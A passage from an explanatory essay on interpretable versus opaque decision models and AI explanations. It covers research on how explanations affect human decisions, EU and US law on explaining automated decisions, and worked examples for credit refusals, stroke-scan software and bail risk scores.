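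Counterfactuals did improve overall accuracy, although people found them less understandable. A bank that asked its staff which explanation was clearest might have rejected the most useful one. Confidence scores help only if they match how often the model is right. If a model is right about only 70% of the applications it scores at 95% confidence, the score will encourage staff to accept its mistakes.

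### The most an explanation could add

When an explanation fails in an experiment, it may be a bad explanation, or there may have been little left for it to improve. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose a way to tell these apart. They describe a decision by four things:

- the state, an unknown fact that matters, such as whether a patient has a disease
- the signal, which is everything the decision-maker sees, including the patient's data, the model's prediction and any explanation
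- the action, such as whether to do a biopsy
- the utility, a score for each combination of action and state.

They compare people with an ideal decision-maker who knows how likely each state is given each signal and always chooses the action with the highest expected score. Let R₀ be the ideal decision-maker's expected score when they know only how common the disease is, and R_X their expected score when they also see the patient's data. The difference, R_X − R₀, is the most anyone could gain from using the data.

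In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, a biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, while leaving the patient alone scores 0.5 either way. If 40 of 100 patients have the disease, biopsying everyone scores 40 and biopsying no one scores 50, so R₀ is 50. Suppose 35 of the 50 patients with abnormal scans have the disease, as do 5 of the 50 with normal scans. Biopsying only the patients with abnormal scans scores 35 for them and 25 for the rest, a total of 60. Using the scans is therefore worth at most 10 points. For real chest x-rays and blood tests, Guo and colleagues estimated a similar value of about 12 points per 100 patients.

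A computer generates a heatmap from a patient's scan and the model's prediction, so the heatmap can't add any information about the patient. An ideal decision-maker, who already uses all the information in the scan and the prediction, would gain nothing from it. Explanations can help only because real people miss some of the information in front of them. An explanation might make a pattern easier to notice, or help someone judge whether the prediction is right.

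Suppose doctors have the scan and the prediction but no heatmap. They choose 50 patients for a biopsy, 30 of whom have the disease, so they score 30 + 25 = 55, which leaves 5 points to gain. With the heatmap, they again choose 50 patients, but 32 have the disease, so they score 57, gaining 2 of the possible 5 points. Guo and colleagues call the 10 points the theoretic value of explanation, the 5 points its human-complementary value and the 2 points its behavioural value.

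If 34 of the original 50 patients had had the disease, the doctors would have scored 59, and even a perfect explanation could have added only one point. An experiment with a few dozen doctors would probably miss a gain that small. Researchers can find out in advance how much room there is for improvement by first testing people without explanations.

The limit assumes that doctors know nothing beyond the recorded data. A doctor who has talked to the patient might score more than 60. To check for this, Guo and colleagues also give the ideal decision-maker the doctors' decisions. If the ideal score rises, the doctors must have known something that wasn't in the data, and the higher score becomes the new limit.

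### Fake reviews and positive reviews

Guo and colleagues applied their method to two earlier studies. People judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive in Lai and Tan's study, and whether book and beer reviews were positive or negative in the study by Bansal and colleagues. In both, the utility was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table shows how explanations changed people's accuracy.

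| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Heatmap of influential words | +10 | 7 to 13 |
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Two similar reviews | +8 | 4 to 11 |
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Random words highlighted | +7 | 3 to 10 |
| Book reviews | Four kinds | 0 to +1 | all include 0 |
| Beer reviews | Four kinds | −2 to 0 | one entirely below 0 |

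People were poor at spotting deception without explanations. Their decisions captured only about a fifth of the value available in the reviews, so explanations could have helped a lot. In the book and beer reviews, the explanations added almost no useful information to what people's own decisions already captured. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted this failure, but they made the calculation after Bansal's team had published its results, so a new experiment would be a better test.

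The random highlighting is a reason to be cautious about the gains in the hotel study. It contains no information about why the model reached its prediction, yet it raised accuracy by 7 points, and its interval overlaps with that of the real heatmap. One possible reason is that anything resembling an explanation made people more willing to follow the model. This counts as a benefit under Guo and colleagues' measure, which depends only on whether final decisions improve, but the same willingness would do harm if the model were biased.

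The limits are also approximate. Every review is different, so a computer that treated each one separately could memorise the right answers. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar reviews. They point out that the calculated limit is then guaranteed to hold only if participants also see the grouped information, whereas those in Lai and Tan's and Bansal's experiments read whole reviews.

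The method also requires a correct answer that someone can eventually check. A hospital can use it to test whether an explanation improves diagnoses, but it cannot be used to determine whether someone who is refused benefits is owed a reason.

### Using people as a safeguard

Advocates of interpretable models can't assume that a judge or clerk will catch a readable model's mistakes. Their case is stronger when someone has time to study the model before it is used. A court could ask a statistician to read a rule list, identify the kinds of defendant for whom its predictions are likely to be wrong, and warn judges when such a defendant appears. The experiment with apartments suggests that these warnings would help judges more than seeing the rules would.

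Advocates of opaque models face the same difficulty with explanations added afterwards. Clinicians who saw heatmaps still followed a biased model, so a hospital can't rely on heatmaps to protect patients from one. It has to check for bias before clinicians use the model, by comparing error rates across groups of patients. Guo and colleagues note that general information about a model's accuracy can sometimes be more useful than an explanation of a single output, if it leads people to use their own knowledge. For example, a doctor who is told that the model is unreliable for patients over 80 knows when to ignore it.

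The experiments described here don't show whether people make better final decisions with an interpretable model or with an opaque model and an added explanation, because none of them compared the two. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues compared showing a model's weights with hiding them, and Bell and colleagues tested only whether people understood the models.

A deployer can test whether human review reduces errors by giving reviewers past cases with known outcomes. Review makes decisions safer only if it corrects more mistakes than it introduces. Suppose the model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 cases. If reviewers correct 30 of these mistakes but overturn 45 recommendations that were right, the number of wrong decisions rises from 100 to 115. The deployer could then ask reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the model's, or add warnings about unusual cases, and run the test again.

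## What laws and guidelines require, and how they could fit the context

The law may require a deployer to provide explanations even where they don't improve decisions. The laws and guidance described here mostly require explanations, and none requires an interpretable model. They differ in who must receive the explanations: the person affected by a decision, the staff who use a model, or a regulator.

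### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects, with some exceptions. When an organisation does make such a decision, Articles 13 to 15 entitle the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". *The black box and the physician* (Desmoulin, 2024) describes a major debate among lawyers about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation.

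The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) settled part of that debate in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because she failed an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good. An Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR by not explaining the assessment. The court that had to enforce this finding then asked the CJEU what the agency must do in practice.

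According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the ruling, the organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell them how far different data would have changed the result. Sending them the algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm is not a concise and intelligible explanation.

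The ruling does not favour either type of model. A lender that sent a refused applicant all forty curves of a GAM would not comply, because it would only be sending an algorithm. With the three-feature card from the earlier example, it could comply by showing how the applicant's 45 points added up. With the boosted trees, it could name the three features and report from its reruns that a clean payment record alone would not have been enough, but a clean record and an income of £30,000 would have been.

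Rudin complained in 2018 that it was unclear whether the GDPR required explanations to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. The requirement to describe the procedure "actually applied" partly resolves this. A lender that trains a short tree to imitate its boosted trees, then describes the short tree to applicants, is describing a procedure it didn't apply. Reruns avoid this problem because they are true of the model itself. SHAP shares are harder to classify because they come from the real model but, in the earlier example, wrongly implied that removing the missed payment would reverse the refusal.

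The CJEU also limited companies' use of trade secrets to avoid disclosure. A company that considers its formula secret must give the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. National law can't have a general rule excluding access to trade secrets, and datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* notes that an Austrian provision was unlawful for this reason. Disclosure helps when a model is opaque because it is secret, but a court that obtains a complex neural network may still not understand it.

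A lender might try to escape these duties by having a clerk sign every refusal, so that the decision isn't fully automated. The CJEU (2023) made this harder in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, by holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. But if the clerk really weighs the score against other evidence, Article 22 probably doesn't apply.

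The wording of Article 22 may also change, so a lender planning a system for 2028 can't assume it will stay the same. The European Commission has proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that under the proposal, Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. National governments then negotiated a draft that appeared to drop this change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). By June, the AI part of the package had a provisional deal but the privacy part did not (Truth on the Market, *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, 2026).

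### The EU AI Act

The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because they have a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education, credit assessment or law enforcement. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product, such as a medical device, that is already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires providers, the companies that develop systems, to make a system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Providers must give deployers instructions that cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, and the circumstances that could make it less accurate or create risks. When appropriate, the instructions must also cover its performance for particular groups and the data used to train and test it. A description of the system's ability to explain its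 outputs is required only "where applicable", so a provider can apparently sell a system without that ability if deployers can still interpret and use the output.

Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer (*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, 2025). They must also be able to interpret an output correctly, override it and stop the system (*Article 14*). The power to override may achieve little by itself. In the experiment with a deliberately biased model, clinicians were free to ignore the model, but it still made them less accurate.

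Deployers cannot yet rely on either article, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both a few days before they were due to apply on 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and to countries that had not set up their supervisory authorities in time. It also weakens a duty that supports human oversight. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they must take measures to support that knowledge.

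The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people the right to an explanation when a deployer uses the output of an Annex III system to make a decision that significantly affects them, and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right excludes critical infrastructure and applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it.

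AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, has published an argument that Article 86 may have little practical effect because the GDPR already contains an equivalent right. That seems too pessimistic about decisions in which a person plays a real part. A decision by a clerk who weighs a credit score against other evidence may fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but it still rests partly on the system's output. Article 86 also fits Buijsman's view that what matters is whether someone can explain the final decision. A clerk with good reasons of their own could satisfy much of Article 86 without knowing how the model works.

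The consumer group BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that an explanation must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. Article 86 requires only that explanations be "clear and meaningful", but the CJEU has already linked similar words in the GDPR to the ability to challenge a decision, so it may well interpret Article 86 the same way.

It is uncertain how many people can use Article 86 yet. The article applies from 2 August 2026, according to a consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025). The July amendments changed neither the article nor the Act's general starting date, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms the date. But the rules that classify the uses in Annex III as high-risk apply only from December 2027, and the Act covers high-risk systems that were on the market before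 then only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but a lender with a model from 2025 could argue that its applicants have no right under Article 86 until it redesigns the model. Courts will have to decide whether that argument succeeds.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have required American lenders that refuse credit to give the applicant the specific main reasons or explain how to obtain them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. The reasons must be factors the lender actually used, but the lender needn't explain how a factor counted against the applicant. A lender can therefore cite "length of employment" without saying how long would have been enough.

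Even with a readable scorecard, the lender has to decide which reasons were the main ones. The official commentary on Regulation B accepts several methods. One compares the applicant's points on each feature with the average for applicants who only just passed, and another uses the average for all applicants. The table shows both methods for the applicant who scored 45 on the earlier card, using invented averages.

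| Feature | Applicant | Average of people who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 15 | 20 | 5 | 27 | 12 |
| Years in job | 10 | 11 | 1 | 13 | 3 |
| Missed payments | 20 | 31 | 11 | 29 | 9 |

Missed payments are the main reason under the first method and income under the second. Changing to an interpretable model doesn't remove the choice of reference point, which SHAP also requires. But with the card, the applicant can redo the sum and see everything the short list of reasons leaves out.

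The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the main federal regulator for consumer lending, stated in a 2022 circular that under these rules a lender can't use a complex algorithm if this prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. It also warned that lenders must be able to check the accuracy of post-hoc explanations, which may be impossible for some opaque models. In a second circular, in 2023, the bureau added that lenders can't just tick the closest reason on a standard form if it isn't the real one.

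An agency can withdraw its circulars, and the Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. A lender is therefore safer relying on the Act and Regulation B, which require lenders to give specific reasons, than on either circular. Neither the Act nor the regulation makes an exception for models that are hard to explain.

### Guidance from other public bodies

In Britain, the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute published *Explaining decisions made with AI* in 2020, after the citizens' juries. It describes six kinds of explanation, covering the reasons for a decision, the people responsible, the data, fairness, safety and performance, and the likely impact. Organisations choose among them according to the field and the person affected. The guidance comes closer than the laws above to preferring a type of model, by encouraging organisations to consider interpretable models first when the stakes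 are high. It is not binding, and Parliament rewrote the British rules on automated decisions in 2025, so organisations have to read it alongside the newer law.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four voluntary principles in 2021. A system should give reasons for its outputs, its users should be able to understand those reasons, the reasons should correctly reflect how the system works, and the system should operate only within the conditions it was designed for. NIST treats understandability and accuracy as separate requirements, which is useful because an explanation can be short and clear but false, or accurate but too long to follow.

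Bank supervisors have begun to consider relaxing their expectations about explainability. *Managing explanations* (2025), a paper for the Bank for International Settlements by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, observes that existing rules on managing models often assume that banks can explain their models. It suggests allowing less explainable models when they perform better, as long as the bank controls the risks. It suggests tighter limits for calculating how much capital a bank must hold, such as restricting complex models to certain kinds of loan.

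| Rule or guidance | Who receives the explanation | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13–15 and 22 | The person subject to an automated decision | In force, with changes proposed |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The deployer | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The staff who oversee the system | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected by an Annex III system | In force since August 2026, but its reach is unclear |
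| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The refused applicant | In force |
| ICO guidance | Mainly the person affected | Not binding |
| NIST principles | The system's users | Voluntary |

### Guidelines that require interpretable models

Rudin has proposed two rules that would go further than any of these. Under the stronger one, nobody could use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. Selling the opaque model could then count as false advertising. She suggests paying developers a lump sum to make up for lost licence fees, and publishing the model.

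Under the weaker rule, an organisation that introduced an opaque model would have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. To do this, it would have to try them, and outsiders could then judge whether the extra accuracy was worth the opacity. Rudin thinks the stronger rule could at least stop companies from selling models that predict reoffending, and possibly credit-scoring models. She concedes that applying it too broadly could discourage companies from entering fields where machine learning might help.

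Both rules depend on someone making a serious effort to find a good interpretable model, but an organisation that wants to use or sell an opaque one has little reason to try. For example, a company selling the support vector machine from the FICO comparison could report its small advantage over the seven-leaf tree and leave out the additive risk model, which is interpretable and was more accurate than both. Rudin complains about comparisons between a decision tree method from 1984 and a deep learning model from 2018.

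A company could also comply in form only, with a short scorecard whose features mean nothing to its readers.

A regulator could fix much of this for tabular data. It could name the methods that everyone must try, including an EBM and a sparse model, and require features that people can describe. It could also set the largest acceptable gap before anyone sees the results, as the researchers did in the heart attack study. Outsiders could submit rival models for testing on data that only the regulator holds. With these additions, Rudin's weaker rule looks worthwhile for tabular data and would probably take little effort to follow. It would be much harder to apply to images, because researchers disagree about which models count as interpretable and how accurate they are.

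### Guidelines that require an explanation from every system

French medical law comes close to requiring explanations everywhere. According to Desmoulin, a 2021 bioethics law requires health professionals to inform patients about systems that learn from large datasets, and requires designers to make the operation of these systems explainable to users. Winikoff and colleagues point out that an EU expert group's general checklist for trustworthy AI has just two questions about explanation: whether the organisation explained the system's decisions to users, and whether it keeps surveying users to check that they understand them.

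A universal duty has advantages because no deployer can avoid it by claiming that its case is special, and a regulator can easily check whether people received an explanation. But an explanation can be false or useless, and Rudin argues that poor explanations can easily undermine such policies. For example, a lender could truthfully answer yes to both questions on the checklist if its applicants received a false explanation and found it clear.

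The duty to explain also costs money where few people want an explanation. For diagnosing strokes, most of the citizens' jurors preferred a more accurate system that didn't explain its decisions.

A fidelity test would make universal duties more useful. Winikoff and colleagues suggest changing the factors given as reasons and checking whether the system's behaviour changes. Suppose the lender tells the applicant that the boosted trees refused the loan because of the missed payment. An inspector who reran the model without the missed payment would get a lower estimate but the same refusal, so the explanation would mislead anyone who thought the missed payment had decided the outcome. An inspector could run this test on a sample of letters without understanding the model.

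### Guidelines that start from the user's purpose

An organisation can use Winikoff and colleagues' scoresheet to specify what people need from a system before buying one, or to compare systems. The scoresheet has no total score. It covers how reliable the explanations are, what types of question the system can answer, whether users can ask for more detail, whether explanations come with a level of confidence, and whether they state how far they generalise. For example, a lender might tell an applicant that income decided the case, but that this explanation applies only to people with at most one missed payment.

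An older standard, IEEE P7001, rates transparency for each group of people on a scale. For users, the scale runs from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (explanations that continually adapt to the user), with general information about the system and answers to "why" and "what if" questions in between. This makes systems easy to rank, but a higher level isn't always more useful. For example, an applicant whose payment was wrongly recorded needs to see the record, and a system that answers every "what if" question might not show it. The scoresheet avoids this problem by listing features separately, so a buyer can decide which ones matter.

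This flexibility also makes the scoresheet hard to enforce. It has no pass mark, and developers can rate the reliability of their own explanations as "high". A lender could declare that its explanations are meant to help people improve their prospects, give everyone an income target, and never tell them what they would need to know to dispute a refusal. A regulator could check 500 lenders against a fixed rule by sampling their letters. But if each lender decides for itself what applicants need, it can save money by deciding they need very little, and the regulator must assess 500 separate arguments.

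Lawmakers, not deployers, should probably decide the purpose of an explanation for each type of decision. American credit law already works this way. Every refused applicant is entitled to specific reasons, and a lender can't avoid giving them by arguing that its customers don't want them. Deployers could still provide more than the law requires. Such rules take time to write and can't anticipate every new use of AI, so decisions that no specific rule covers would still need a general right like the one in Article 86.

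### A procedure for choosing and checking a model

A deployer could combine these approaches in five steps:

1. List everyone who must do something with an explanation, and what each of them must do.
2. Decide how much fidelity each task requires.
3. Build a good interpretable model and test it on the same held-out cases as the opaque one.
4. Convert the accuracy gap into extra errors, and compare these with what people gain from being able to follow the model.
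5. Decide how to detect mistakes in use, and what result would lead to changing or withdrawing the model.

The deployer should complete the first two steps, and set the largest gap it would accept, before it sees any accuracy results. Otherwise it can adjust its requirements to suit the model it already prefers.

### A credit refusal

An applicant who is refused a loan may want to correct the record, dispute the lender's reasoning or plan a new application. The lender's staff have to answer questions about the decision, and a supervisor has to check the whole system. Explanations need to be most faithful to the model when an applicant disputes the reasoning, because the stated reasons must then be exactly the ones the model used, unless a member of staff decides the case again without the model.

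The lender should therefore try several interpretable models, such as an EBM, a sparse GAM and a scorecard, and compare them with boosted trees and a current tabular foundation model. On the FICO data, using an interpretable model did not reduce accuracy, but the lender has to repeat the test on its own applicants.

Suppose a foundation model makes 60 fewer errors per 10,000 applications, and each error costs £1,000 on average. Choosing the interpretable model would then cost £60,000 a year. The lender should subtract the savings from reviews it would no longer need because applicants and staff can see the rule, and from mistaken refusals that people would overturn by disputing the model's reasoning. It shouldn't count wrongly recorded payments, because applicants could find those with either model. For a gap this small, the interpretable model seems the better choice, since the lender needs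 accurate reasons for every refusal anyway.

The lender could approve a small random sample of applicants who narrowly failed, to learn whether it is refusing people who would have repaid. If their average predicted risk of default is 25% but only 15% of them default, the lender is refusing too many people like them. The lender should also compare error rates between groups. The EU's July 2026 regulation makes this easier by allowing more deployers to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

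### A stroke scan

A hospital might want software that detects blocked arteries on brain scans and alerts the stroke team. A doctor has minutes to decide whether to treat the patient, and needs to know where to look and when to distrust the alert. The patient or their family may later ask why the hospital did or didn't act. The hospital must know whether the system misses strokes.

A highlighted area on the scan needs only moderate fidelity if the doctor uses it to find the artery and then examines the artery directly. The doctor must not treat a sensible-looking highlight as proof that the model works. Information about testing may be more useful than any picture. Desmoulin analysed 15 interviews with professionals in cancer care and forms from seven neurologists testing a system for multiple sclerosis. The participants cared far more about training data and validation than about the algorithm's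 internal logic, but all were involved in developing medical AI, so other doctors may differ.

The hospital can still ask a developer to try a concept bottleneck model, with concepts such as "blocked artery" or "swelling". Suppose that among 1,000 patients with a blocked artery, the opaque model misses 60 and the concept model misses 90. Doctors also read the scans, and with the opaque model they catch 48 of the 60 missed cases, leaving 12 undetected. To do as well with the concept model, they would have to catch 78 of the 90, or 87% instead of 80%. Being able to see and correct the concepts might make that possible. The hospital can test this by having doctors read the same past scans with each model, in random order and with long gaps between sessions. If doctors still miss more cases with the concept model, the hospital should use the opaque one.

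Once the system is in use, the hospital can't judge it by its alerts alone, because those don't include the strokes it missed. Someone must also read the scans that didn't trigger an alert and compare them with the final diagnoses. The hospital should repeat this check after buying a new scanner, and warn doctors about any group of patients for whom the system is less reliable.

The patient's right to an explanation depends on how the law classifies the software. The AI Act's "right to explanation" (Article 86) covers only the uses listed in Annex III. Desmoulin mentions this right in connection with medical devices, but software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device falls outside it. Annex III does include emergency patient triage systems, so the right might cover software that decides which patients doctors see first.

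### A bail decision

A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial must be able to combine a risk score with facts that the model leaves out. The defendant's lawyer has to check the inputs and may dispute the scoring rule itself, often in a short hearing. Since the defendant could lose their liberty because of the score, the explanation must match the model exactly. Wisconsin's supreme court required less in 2016, when it allowed judges to consider COMPAS risk scores at sentencing even though defendants couldn't see how the tool weighed its inputs, as long as reports carried warnings about its limits.

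An interpretable model is a realistic option here. Besides the three-rule list, Rudin describes a five-item scorecard that predicts arrest within three years of release. A computer chose the items and their points, which are all 1 or −1. She traces such scorecards to 1928, when the criminologist Burgess gave people points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". Anyone who read Burgess's card could object to those items, but that did not make the card fair. The court should therefore ask outsiders, including defence lawyers, to review the items before it adopts a card.

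In Broward County, the measured accuracy of the rule list and COMPAS was almost the same. That result doesn't fully answer the question for bail, because the list predicts arrest within two years, while a judge needs to know whether the defendant will miss a hearing or commit a crime before trial. The court would have to train and test new models on those outcomes. If the interpretable model were half a percentage point less accurate, it would make 25 more errors in 5,000 cases, and the court should find out how many of these would be needless detentions. Most of the citizens' jurors gave up at least 10 points of accuracy for some explanation when the decision concerned offenders, so many people would probably accept a loss this small.

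Once the model is in use, the court can't observe what detained defendants would have done if released. It can learn something from differences between judges if it assigns cases to them at random. Suppose two judges each see 1,000 defendants. The lenient judge releases 800, and 128 of them miss a hearing or are arrested. The strict judge releases 600, and 84 of them do. If the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would, the 200 extra people released account for the 44 extra failures, a rate of 22%. If the model puts the average risk of people like these 200 at 40%, its estimate is far too high, and the court should correct it before judges detain more of them.
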